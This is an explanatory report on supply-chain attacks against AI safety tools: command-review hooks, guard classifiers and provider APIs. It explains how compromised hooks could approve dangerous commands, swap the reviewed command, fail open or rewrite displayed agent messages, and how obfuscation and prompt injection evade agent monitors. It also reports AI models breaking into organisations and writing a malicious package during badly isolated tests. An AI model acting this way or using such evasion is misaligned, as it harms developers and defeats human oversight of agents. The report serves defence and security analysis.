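# Supply-chain compromise of AI safety tools: classifier models, provider APIs and hook packages

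## The parts of an AI safety tool and what it means to compromise them

An AI safety tool is software that checks what an AI system reads, writes or does. It may attach a label such as "low risk", explain in a sentence what an action does, or block the action. Developers usually build these tools partly from software packages, trained models that other people publish, and models that companies run on their own servers and rent out. Anyone who gains control of one of these parts at its supplier can change what the tool reports to everyone who uses it. Security engineers call this a supply-chain compromise.

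Ordinary software is also vulnerable to supply-chain compromise, but safety tools deserve separate treatment because people act on their output. A developer who sees "low risk" next to a command has less reason to read the command, so a false label can do damage even if the software that produced it never accesses a file.

### One command, step by step

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many of these are shell commands, lines of text that the operating system carries out directly, for example to list or delete a folder. Suppose a developer has installed a tool called the command reviewer, which reviews each shell command before it runs. The tool is hypothetical, but all of its parts exist.

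The developer asks the agent to get an old project working again. The agent finds that a component is missing and proposes a command that downloads a script from an unfamiliar website and runs it at once. The command is risky because nobody has read the script.

The proposal goes to the host program, the software that runs the agent and carries out its commands. Before carrying out the command, the host program calls a hook, a command or service that it calls automatically at a set moment. According to the *Hooks reference* for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the hook receives a structured description of the pending action, including the full text of the command. A developer can use filters to run the hook only for shell commands, or only for shell commands of one type. Anthropic's example is a short script that looks for a forced deletion of a whole folder. If the script finds one,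 it returns "deny" with a reason, and Claude Code blocks the command and passes the reason to the model. Otherwise, the script returns nothing and Claude Code's normal permission rules apply.

The command reviewer's hook came in a hook package. A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. An installer program downloads it from a registry, a public service such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, and the installer downloads those too, along with their own dependencies. The developer may therefore have received code written by dozens of strangers when installing this one package.

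A hook can search for dangerous words, as Anthropic's script does, but the agent can write the same action in many ways, so the command reviewer passes the command to a model. This could be a guard classifier, which its makers trained to label text or actions as safe or unsafe. In that case, the developer downloads a checkpoint (the model's saved weights and the files needed to load them) from a model hub such as Hugging Face and runs the classifier on their own machine. The package can instead send the command to a provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it through an API, which is an interface that lets one program send requests to another and get answers back.

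Both designs return a label and an explanation. For the download command, a good answer would be "high risk", with the explanation "downloads a program from an unknown site and runs it without inspection". The package passes both to the host program, and then a person or a rule decides whether to run the command. A person sees the command, the label and the explanation, and clicks yes or no. A rule might run every command labelled "low risk" and ask the developer about the rest.

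| Part | Who supplies it | What the developer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Host program | The agent's maker | It calls the hook every time and acts on the answer |
| Hook package and its dependencies | Package maintainers, through a registry | The maintainers mean well, and nobody else can publish in their name |
| Guard classifier | A company or research group, through a model hub | The weights behave as their publishers describe, on all inputs |
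| Provider's model | The provider, through an API | The model behind the name is the one the developer tested |
| Relay, if there is one | Whoever runs the service between developer and provider | It passes requests and answers on unchanged |
| Decision rule | The developer or an employer | It has no exceptions wider than its author intended |

Developers of safety classifiers also depend on suppliers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, released a guard classifier for financial, medical and legal conversations, with public code, data and weights. It labels chat text, so a command reviewer would need a different model, but the way the team built it is fairly typical. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts for the specialised subjects, and other prompts came from public collections of conversations. Three commercial models from different developers then sorted each sample into one of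 13 categories of harm or an "unharmful" category, and the team kept a sample only if at least two models chose the same category. A developer who downloads this checkpoint therefore relies on Choi and colleagues and on each data set and model that shaped the labels. The majority vote offers some protection because a fault in one labelling model would not settle a label alone, but it does not protect against a change to the finished weights.

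### Products of this kind in 2026

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has the nearest real counterpart to the command reviewer. In June, GitHub (2026), the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the editor's Copilot agent, announced that prompts to confirm a terminal command would include AI-generated risk levels and short safety explanations. According to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*, a badge marks each command as safe, needing caution, or needing careful review. Microsoft classes the feature as experimental and turns it on by default. The editor's February release also added hooks that can block a command before it runs (GitHub, 2026).

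With the badge, a person makes the decision, using the model's output as advice. Microsoft also offers a setting called Assisted permissions, in which a language model assesses each action and only those it does not approve go to a person. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that this assessment can be wrong and says that manual approval is the default.

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the person. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the developer's own rules apply first. File reads and most edits inside the working folder then pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is only the name of the rule the action broke. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes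 back to asking the person.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox and explains its decisions. In the paper's illustrative picture of use within OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, which denied 7. A change to the reviewer would therefore affect a small share of Codex's actions, but those are the ones that can reach beyond the sandbox.

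These built-in features have fairly short supply chains, because one company can supply the host program, the reviewing model and the servers. Add-on tools have longer ones. Hammad's *I built a Claude Code plugin that blocks compromised packages before installation* presents a hook package called attach-guard. When the agent tries to install a package, attach-guard intercepts the command and requests a score from an outside company, Socket.dev, through its API. It denies packages that score below 50 out of 100 and flags those between 50 and 70. Anyone who installs attach-guard to catch supply-chain compromises must also trust Hammad, his publishing account and Socket.dev.

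These verdicts matter more when people would not have checked carefully without them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, while the auto mode classifier blocked the same commands in 937. The gap may differ in daily work, because the testers worked in a test environment where they had little of their own to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the testers refused so rarely that if a compromised classifier approves a dangerous command, a person who sees it later will probably not catch it.

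### What counts as a supply-chain compromise

A supply-chain compromise is a hostile change to a component, made before the component reaches the person who trusts and uses it.

"Change" means a difference between what arrives and what the user has good reason to expect. "Hostile" means that whoever made the change meant it to work against the component's users or the people it protects. The last condition is that the change happens upstream, at the maintainer, the registry, the model hub, the provider or a relay. An intruder who breaks into the developer's laptop and edits the installed classifier can produce the same false labels, but that is an attack on the laptop, not the supply chain. A model behind an API never arrives as a file, so each answer counts as a delivery. A hostile change at the provider therefore meets the condition as soon as it affects an answer.

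Several other problems produce the same symptoms while every component remains as its makers intended.

Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes prompt injection as instructions in files, web pages or tool outputs that are meant to redirect an agent. In the running example, someone might have planted a sentence in one of the old project's text files to convince the reviewing model that downloads from the unfamiliar site are safe, without altering the hook package or the classifier. Designers can reduce this exposure by limiting what the classifier reads. Anthropic removes the results of earlier tool calls from the requests that Claude Code sends to its classifier, so text in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. OpenAI's reviewer does see relevant tool outputs. Limiting the input gives no protection if someone has altered the classifier itself.

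An adversarial input also leaves the tool's components unchanged. The attacker crafts the item under review so that an intact classifier misjudges it, and the item need not contain any instruction. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" (reductions in an asset's stated value to allow for risk) in asset valuations. A general classifier that does not recognize the financial term may not flag the request. Similarly, an attacker can write a dangerous shell command in an unusual form. Microsoft acknowledges that obfuscated commands can evade the pattern rules its editor uses to approve terminal commands.

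Classifiers make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. In Anthropic's study, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Error rates of this size help an attacker avoid detection, because a single wrong label from a compromised classifier looks like an ordinary mistake.

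An unpatched vulnerability is a flaw that a maintainer left in by accident and has not yet fixed. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes flaws in the Copilot Chat extension that could have let attackers leak access tokens, read sensitive files or run code without the user's confirmation. An attacker could exploit them by planting hostile text, for instance in a public bug report. The case combined prompt injection with vulnerabilities, but it was not a supply-chain compromise because nobody had tampered with the extension. A vulnerability can lead to one if an attacker uses a flaw in a maintainer's or registry's systems to publish an altered package.

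An announced model update changes a component and can change the labels, but it lacks hostile intent and users can find out about it. When auto mode appeared in March, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its classifier seemed to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's later documentation gives Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. This change would give a developer who tested the classifier in March good reason to test it again, without suggesting an attack.

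### Three hard cases

Suppose an attacker publishes a package whose name differs by one letter from that of the command reviewer's hook package, and the developer mistypes the name and installs the attacker's package. This is a supply-chain compromise by substitution. Although the genuine package is unchanged, what matters is the component that ends up inside the tool, and that component is hostile. Substitution calls for different defences from tampering. Better security at the genuine project would not have prevented this compromise, because the developer never downloaded anything from it.

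A provider's unannounced model change is harder to judge from outside. Suppose the provider replaces the model behind an API name with a cheaper one without telling anyone, and the new model labels the download command "medium risk". The component has changed upstream, and the developer had reason to expect that it wouldn't. If the provider only wanted to save money, there was no hostile intent, so the change is a failure of disclosure and not a compromise, however bad the labels become. It would be a compromise if an intruder made the same replacement, or if an employee made it to let certain commands pass.

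In all of these versions, the developer sees that the tool keeps its familiar name but returns different labels. Some products let users see a little more. For example, Anthropic documents how to record which model Claude Code's classifier requests used, and says that Claude Code falls back to another model if the default is unavailable. When Anthropic's servers carry out the review as part of the main model request, that record has no entry for the classifier. Users can measure that a provider's labels have changed, but because labels don't show motives, they often cannot tell whether the change was a compromise until somebody investigates.

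The remaining case is a maintainer who turns hostile. This person has published the hook package honestly for years and is authorised to release new versions, but one day releases a version that labels certain commands as safe when they are not. The definition still covers this case because it depends on the purpose and location of the change, regardless of permission. A narrower definition that required unauthorised access would exclude this maintainer but include a thief who stole the maintainer's password and sent users the same file from the same account. Hammad built attach-guard after attackers used hijacked maintainer accounts to publish compromised versions of axios on npm and litellm on PyPI, both under the packages' real names.

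### Four kinds of harm

A compromised command reviewer can hurt the developer in four ways: it can give a wrong label, give a wrong explanation, silently stop checking, or attack its host. These harms differ in what the attacker needs and in who might notice.

If the classifier mislabels the download command as "low risk" and a rule decides, the script runs without anyone seeing the command. If a person decides, the outcome depends on how closely that person reads. An attacker can use a backdoor that makes the classifier mislabel only inputs with a certain feature. A reviewer that marks routine commands as dangerous also causes harm, because it interrupts its user all day. Trębacz and colleagues observe that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write very broad exceptions. They found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning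 with "python".

A wrong explanation can accompany a correct label. The reviewer might reasonably label a command "medium risk" but falsely say that it installs a missing component from the project's own website. The developer then weighs the risk against a benefit that does not exist. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises people to check the actual commands, paths and addresses, not only the agent's explanation. Claude Code's manual prompt makes this possible by showing the command with a short description. The advice helps people who can read shell commands, but people who can't read them depend most on the explanation. In automatic systems, a false explanation may mislead a model instead of a person. Codex, for example, returns the reviewer's rationale to the main agent, which then looks for another way to do its task.

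A check can also stop working without anybody noticing. Anthropic's example script returns nothing when it finds no danger, so a hook altered to always return nothing looks the same as one that found no danger. The command then passes to the remaining permission rules, which may or may not stop it. The effect of a broken check depends heavily on the host program, and products differ, even within one company. Claude Code lets a hook call a tool on an outside server, and Anthropic specifies that the action goes ahead if the server is not connected or the tool reports an error. Engineers say that such a check fails open. Auto mode fails closed, which means that if Anthropic's server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. An attacker who can only interrupt a check can therefore bypass one that fails open. If the check fails closed, the interruption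 only stops work, and the developer will notice.

A compromised tool can attack its host without relying on the labels it produces. The hook package is code on the developer's machine, and hooks in Claude Code run with Claude Code's environment, the settings that program uses, which sometimes include passwords and access keys. A hostile package can copy those keys while still labelling every command correctly. Tests of the labels would not detect this, and ignoring the labels would give the developer no protection.

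Which of these harms are possible depends on which part is compromised. A hook package can cause all four. A provider or relay can falsify or withhold labels and explanations, but it sends back only text, which does nothing on the developer's machine until other software acts on it. A checkpoint falls between these two cases because its weights produce only labels and text, but the files that load them can include code.

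## Compromised software packages

Every package that a hook package depends on can do the same four kinds of harm as the hook package itself. In 2026, attackers put hostile code into several packages that many AI developers use, including guardrails-ai, which validates the output of AI models.

### How a trusted package becomes hostile

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, often with names that imitate familiar ones. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes attackers injecting malware into packages that already have many users. A developer can install one of these compromised packages even after typing the right name and choosing a project with a good record.

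One way to compromise a package is to steal a publishing credential. To release a new version, a maintainer presents the registry with an API token, a long string that works like a password. Anyone who copies the token can publish under the package's real name until somebody revokes it. The attacker does not need to change the project's public source code, so a developer who reads that code will find nothing wrong.

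Many maintainers publish through a build pipeline (often called CI/CD), a series of automated steps that test, package and upload the code. The pipeline needs access to a publishing credential, so an attacker who can start or change one of its steps may be able to copy the credential or publish a malicious version directly. In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in the pipeline of Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images, and published versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

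Packages and pipelines also rely on other people's software, so if attackers compromise a package's dependency, users download the hostile code along with the package. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, kept a component of the same name on its own server. Users who installed PyTorch's test versions got the attacker's copy instead, and it stole private files.

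A compromised tool in the pipeline is harder for users to notice because they never download it, but it can still steal the credentials that the pipeline uses to publish. PyPI's staff describe a cycle in which malware collects tokens from developers' machines and attackers use those tokens to compromise more packages.

### When the hostile code runs

Hostile code in a package can run during installation, when a program imports (loads) the package, or when Python starts. The last is possible because Python reads certain startup files every time it starts, and a package can add one of these files. The code in that file then runs whenever any Python program starts in the same environment, the set of installed packages that the programs share.

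In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, and reports differ on when the code ran. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported one particular part of the package. Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file that ran the code whenever Python started. PyPI's report describes the malware as running on installation. This difference matters little for 1.82.8, because the code would run the next time Python started anyway. But if HiddenLayer's account is correct, a computer that installed 1.82.7 and never imported the affected part may not have run the code.

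Startup files are a particular problem for a tool like the command reviewer. If its hook is a Python script, the host program starts Python each time the agent proposes a command, and a hostile startup file runs before the check begins. The file could come from an unrelated package installed in the same environment.

Code that runs in this way could also change a safety verdict. A validator is code that checks a model's output and returns a result such as "pass" or "fail". When a Python program imports a validator and other packages, they all run in one process and share its memory. Python does not isolate these packages from each other, so any of them can replace a function that belongs to another, as programmers legitimately do when they test software. A hostile package could replace the function that returns the verdict, or change the verdict after the validator has produced it. The validator's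 files would stay as published, so comparing them with the genuine ones would not reveal the change.

Running the validator in a separate process makes this harder but does not rule it out. Hostile code that runs under the same user account can often rewrite the validator's files, and the change takes effect the next time the validator starts.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The best-documented chain of compromises in 2026 began with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the first break-in to a workflow in Trivy's repository that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with elevated privileges. Attackers used the workflow to steal an access token and take over the repository.

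On 19 March the attackers, a group researchers call TeamPCP, published a poisoned version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A tag is a label for a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough access can move it to another. A pipeline that requested an old version by its tag could therefore receive the attackers' code.

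Checkmarx, another security company, was compromised next, on 23 March. Its tool KICS looks for security mistakes in the files used to set up cloud servers. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko report that KICS used Trivy for scanning and pulled the compromised version into its pipelines. LiteLLM was compromised a day later, and HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes it as the third attack in one campaign.

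The attackers probably chose their targets on purpose. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs calls the pattern deliberate. He explains that scanners and similar tools run in places likely to hold valuable credentials, so compromising one gives an attacker broad access. AI safety tools often run in the same places.

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to more than 100 model APIs in a single format. The command reviewer could use it to pass commands to whichever model the developer prefers. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how the compromised Trivy seems to have reached the library. LiteLLM's pipeline included a security scan that installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it installed the newest one. All steps of the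 pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and other services. Dholakia and Jaff believe the poisoned scanner read those credentials and the attackers then used them to publish to PyPI.

The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that only looked like LiteLLM's.

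LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before quarantine, while PyPI's staff say 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better. The first user report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the shorter window would already have closed. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of 15 to 20 million installs a week, 40 minutes would produce at most about 80,000 downloads, even if every one fetched a malicious version. LiteLLM's maintainers themselves advise anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems, and that is the safer window to use.

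A bug in the malware helped people find it, and without the bug the theft might have gone on for longer. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a user named McMahon saw his computer freeze shortly after Python started. The malware's startup file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings.

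Many victims probably never chose to install LiteLLM. AI agent frameworks and other tools depend on it, and an installer that accepts the newest version would have fetched it automatically. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs worked this way. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, was not affected because its makers had fixed the version of each dependency.

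The stolen data still existed long after the malicious files were gone. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### The guardrails-ai release of 11 May

The compromise of guardrails-ai is the most directly relevant to safety tools. Developers use this open-source Python package to check a language model's output before an application acts on it or displays it. For example, they may require the output to follow a fixed structure or comply with a safety policy. The company that makes the package, Guardrails AI, also runs an online service called Guardrails Hub.

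Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises the maintainers' explanation of the attack. Someone stole an employee's GitHub personal access token, a credential that lets software act in that person's name. The attacker used it to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories. The workflows exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish version 0.10.1 on PyPI and so reach the package's users.

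The malicious version appeared at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. These times come from the maintainers' security advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026) reproduces. The maintainers count anyone who installed version 0.10.1 on 11 May as affected. But the upload happened at about 01:00 UTC on 12 May, so a team in Europe or Asia that searches its installation records only for 11 May could miss an affected installation.

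Gurucul, a security company, compared the package with the previous version, 0.10.0, and found that the attacker had added about 15 lines to one file and changed no others. The new lines ran when a program imported guardrails-ai. On Linux computers, they downloaded a second program from an outside server and ran it. The downloaded file was named after Transformers, a popular machine-learning library, which may have helped it look harmless in a list of files.

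This comparison is good evidence that the release's validators, the code that decides whether an output passes, were the same as in the clean version. It cannot show what the second program did. That program came from the attacker's server, so the attacker could replace it at any time without publishing another version of the package, and two users who installed the same release could have received different programs. Gurucul describes how the program arrived but does not analyse its contents.

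The maintainers' logs leave a similar gap. Guardrails AI saw no requests to its own servers from version 0.10.1 and found no evidence in its system and access logs that user data had left through its systems. But the malicious code contacted the attacker's server, and that traffic would not have passed through Guardrails AI's systems. If the second program copied a user's cloud keys, the evidence would be on the user's machine or network.

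The maintainers' advice was much more cautious than their findings. They told everyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the computer as potentially compromised, replace every credential that software on it could reach, and search their GitHub accounts for workflows or repositories they had not created. They also announced that they would cancel all API keys for Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe, another of their services, on 13 May.

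The incident is CVE-2026-45758 in the public catalogue of security flaws, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) rates its severity 9.6 out of 10. At first, users could only go back to version 0.10.0. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, later listed 0.10.2 as a clean version too in its flaw database.

A second entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* (2026) attributes the malware to the takeover of a PyPI account, dates the discovery to 19 May and links it to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. Despite these differences, it appears to describe the same attack. The maintainers' advisory entered GitHub's database on 19 May, which may explain the later date, and their account of stolen deployment secrets is more specific than "account takeover". The link to the campaign is plausible. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 11 May, the day of the guardrails-ai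 upload, researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including a client library from the model developer Mistral.

### New cases in October and November

LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases then went through a private repository, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish them. Attackers still released a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

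The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which recounts the maintainers' final analysis, traces the compromise to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service was added to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the service and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then obtained the tokens of two engineers.

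The laptop rule might still have stopped the release, but earlier that week the team had relaxed it to let any two engineers start and approve a release. This two-person requirement gave little protection because the attacker had two stolen tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that this time its own pipeline built and signed the malicious version. The source was a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000. Its code ran every time Python started and searched for, among other things, the login files of Claude, Codex and other coding agents. About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials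 to see which AI models they gave access to.

In November, attackers compromised Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, still relied on the genuine core package. The framework therefore worked as usual while a startup file stole credentials in the background, so testing its features would not have revealed the theft.

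PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes. The attacker could still publish and uploaded the second two minutes later. It lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). TechRadar estimates from the usual download rate that people may have downloaded the two versions around 150 times.

| Malicious release | Date in 2026 | How the attacker gained access | When the code ran | Exposure |
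|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March | Compromised Trivy in the build pipeline exposed publishing credentials | On import; 1.82.8 also at every Python start | About 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 h 32 min (PyPI) |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1 | 11 May | An employee's stolen GitHub token exposed deployment secrets | On import, on Linux | Found within about 2 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | A leaked master key led to the owner's and engineers' GitHub tokens | At every Python start | About 1 h 45 min on PyPI |
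| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 17 November | Publishing access that survived the first quarantine | At every Python start | 31 minutes and about 8 minutes |

### Whether any attack changed a safety verdict

No published analysis of these incidents describes a changed safety verdict. Where investigators could examine what the malware did, they found that it stole credentials and, in some cases, prepared to run more code later.

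The attackers' incentives make this unsurprising. A stolen cloud key is useful immediately, whoever owns it, while a false "low risk" label helps an attacker only if the victim's agent then proposes an action the attacker wants. Someone who poisons a popular package reaches thousands of unknown organisations and cannot easily arrange this at each one. Changing verdicts makes more sense against a chosen target, and such an attack would probably have fewer victims and attract less attention.

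The evidence also shows more clearly what the attackers took than what else they could have done. The March version of LiteLLM installed a background program that regularly checked an outside server for more software to run. When Korolevski and Polkovnychenko examined it, the server returned only a placeholder link. The October version checked a file on GitHub for similar instructions, and researchers found that file empty on the day of the attack. Both versions gave the attackers a way to send new code to infected machines, and that code could have tampered with a validator.

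The usual advice after such an incident is to replace credentials and rebuild the affected machines. Anyone who relies on guardrails-ai for safety decisions also has reason to recheck the outputs it approved while version 0.10.1 was installed, though the maintainers' advisory does not include this step. There is no evidence that any of those approvals were wrong, but rechecking the important ones would take little work compared with rebuilding a server.

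The incidents could also have weakened safety checks without any tampering. When PyPI quarantined guardrails-ai, developers could not install even the clean versions from the registry, and the maintainers told them to use GitHub instead. An application that reinstalls its validator at each deployment would have failed to install it during the quarantine. If its developers had set the check to fail open, the application would have run without it.

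### AI agents as authors of malicious packages

AI models can also create malicious packages. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 systems.

It hardly matters to a developer who installs such a package whether a person or a model wrote it. But the incident adds a possible cause, since a company that only wants to measure what its model can do may accidentally release malware to the public through a badly isolated test.

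### What waiting and fixed versions can achieve

Each of the malicious releases in the table was available for less than three hours. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all of these releases. Because a cooldown also delays security fixes, PyPI advises developers to combine it with a scanner that alerts them when they need an urgent update.

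PyPI also recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency and its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the package's contents. The installer then rejects any package whose hash does not match. A version number or tag alone gives weaker protection. In the trivy-action compromise, for example, the attackers changed the tags.

Cooldowns work only if somebody discovers the problem before the waiting period ends. The malware of 2026 was fairly easy to notice because it contacted unfamiliar servers and in one case froze a user's computer. A package that only changed a few verdicts would not need to contact a server or slow anything down. The quick discoveries of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how long such a package would remain in use.

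## Hooks that turn hostile

The malicious packages of 2026 mostly ran when a program imported them or when Python started. Hooks give attackers another way to run code. They also have more influence than an ordinary program, because a hook's output can decide whether the agent's next action goes ahead. The command reviewer needs that influence to work, but anyone who takes over the hook can use it against the developer.

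### What a hook can see and do

A developer sets up a hook in a settings file by naming an event and the command the host program should run when it occurs. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) all work this way, though their events differ. The table lists some of Claude Code's events. What a hook receives and may return determines how it can be misused. In the attacks described below, the hooks ran only at the start of a session.

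| Event in Claude Code | What the hook receives | Protective use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session starts | How the session started | Load the project's safety rules | Run hostile code before the developer has typed anything |
| The user sends a prompt | The text of the prompt | Block a prompt that contains a password | Copy confidential text |
| The agent is about to use a tool | The tool's name and input, such as a shell command | Block a dangerous command | Approve a dangerous command or replace a safe one |
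| Claude Code is about to ask for permission | The tool's name and input | Answer routine requests | Approve a dangerous request on the user's behalf |
| A tool has finished | The input and the result | Remove secrets from the result | Give the model a false result |
| The agent's message appears on screen | The text of the message | Hide access keys | Change what the user reads |

Some hooks receive more data than their task requires. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, every hook that runs during an agent session gets the signed-in user's email address and the path to a file containing the conversation, when these are available. Even a hook that only tidies up code after an edit gets both. Cursor also offers a hook that receives the full contents of each file before the agent reads it, and another that receives the agent's reasoning.

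A hook in Claude Code can return "allow", "deny" or "ask" before a tool runs. "Allow" normally skips the permission prompt, and "ask" shows one. A fourth option, "defer", pauses the action so another program can collect a decision, and works only in non-interactive sessions. If several hooks return different decisions, Claude Code follows the strictest, so one "deny" overrides any number of "allow" decisions.

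The hook can also replace the tool's input, for example to remove a password from a command, and add text that the model reads but that does not appear as a message in the chat. A hostile hook could use this text to steer the agent. However, Anthropic notes that text worded like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, and Claude then shows the text to the user.

Command hooks in Claude Code run with the full permissions of the user's account, so they can read, change or delete any file that the user can.

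Most of these powers are hard to remove without weakening the protection. The command reviewer has to see the whole command to judge it, and if it can't block commands, it can only comment on them. Full account permissions are harder to justify, because reading one command and returning a label and an explanation doesn't by itself require access to the developer's documents or keys.

### A safety hook whose own code has changed

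Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of the command reviewer's hook package, or of one of its dependencies. After the update, the developer's settings file has the same entry and the host program starts a script with the same name, but the script now returns "allow" for commands the attacker wants approved. Because "allow" skips the permission prompt, the developer may never see them.

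The script could also make the host program run a different command from the one it reviewed. For example, suppose the agent proposes to run the project's tests. The script could return "low risk" with the explanation "runs the existing tests", both correct for the proposed command, but include a replacement command in its answer. The host program would then run the replacement, although the explanation the developer read described the original.

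All three products support replacement for good reasons. Cursor's example replaces an ordinary npm installation command with one that installs the versions recorded in the project's lock file, a useful protection. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a Codex hook may return a replacement only together with "allow".

Claude Code has a partial defence in auto mode. If the mode's classifier ran on Anthropic's server, it reviewed the command the model wrote, not the hook's replacement. Claude Code can therefore deny the changed command and let the model propose it again for review. But Anthropic says that in interactive terminal sessions and VS Code sessions that connect directly to its API, a command hook from a settings file or plugin can change shell commands without this denial. Developers who use such hooks can't rely on the denial to expose a replacement.

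A hostile package could hide the difference further by adding a hook that rewrites the agent's messages on screen. If the agent reports that it ran an unexpected command, the developer might instead read that the tests passed. The hook changes only the display, and Claude Code keeps the original text in its session transcript. An investigator can therefore compare the displayed message with the transcript, unless the hostile code has also edited the transcript file.

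### A hook planted by unrelated malware

Any program that can write to the agent's settings file can add a hook, so an attacker can use hooks without compromising a safety tool.

Singh's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes five npm packages that imitated libraries and tools from Microsoft, Supabase and other projects. Two accounts, "superbase" and "micresoft", published all five within an hour. SafeDep's *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* (2026) dates their discovery to 13 May. Each package contained the same Linux program, which ran as soon as npm began to install the package, and a Claude Code settings file with a hook to start the program again at every new session.

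Singh did not report running the program. Text inside it included a server address and references to the user's home folder and to git, which developers use to track code changes. Singh concluded from this text that the program collected credentials and sent them to the server. The conclusion is plausible, but the text is weaker evidence than a recording of the program doing this.

The evidence about the hook has a similar gap. Singh writes that it runs whenever a developer opens Claude Code in the affected project. But npm puts each package in its own folder below the project, while Claude Code reads the project's hooks from the project's own settings file. The hook would therefore run only if somebody, or the malware itself, copied the package's settings file to the right place. Singh mentions this possibility but does not show the malware making the copy. The packages prove that the attackers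 wanted to use Claude Code's hooks, but not that the hook ran on any victim's machine.

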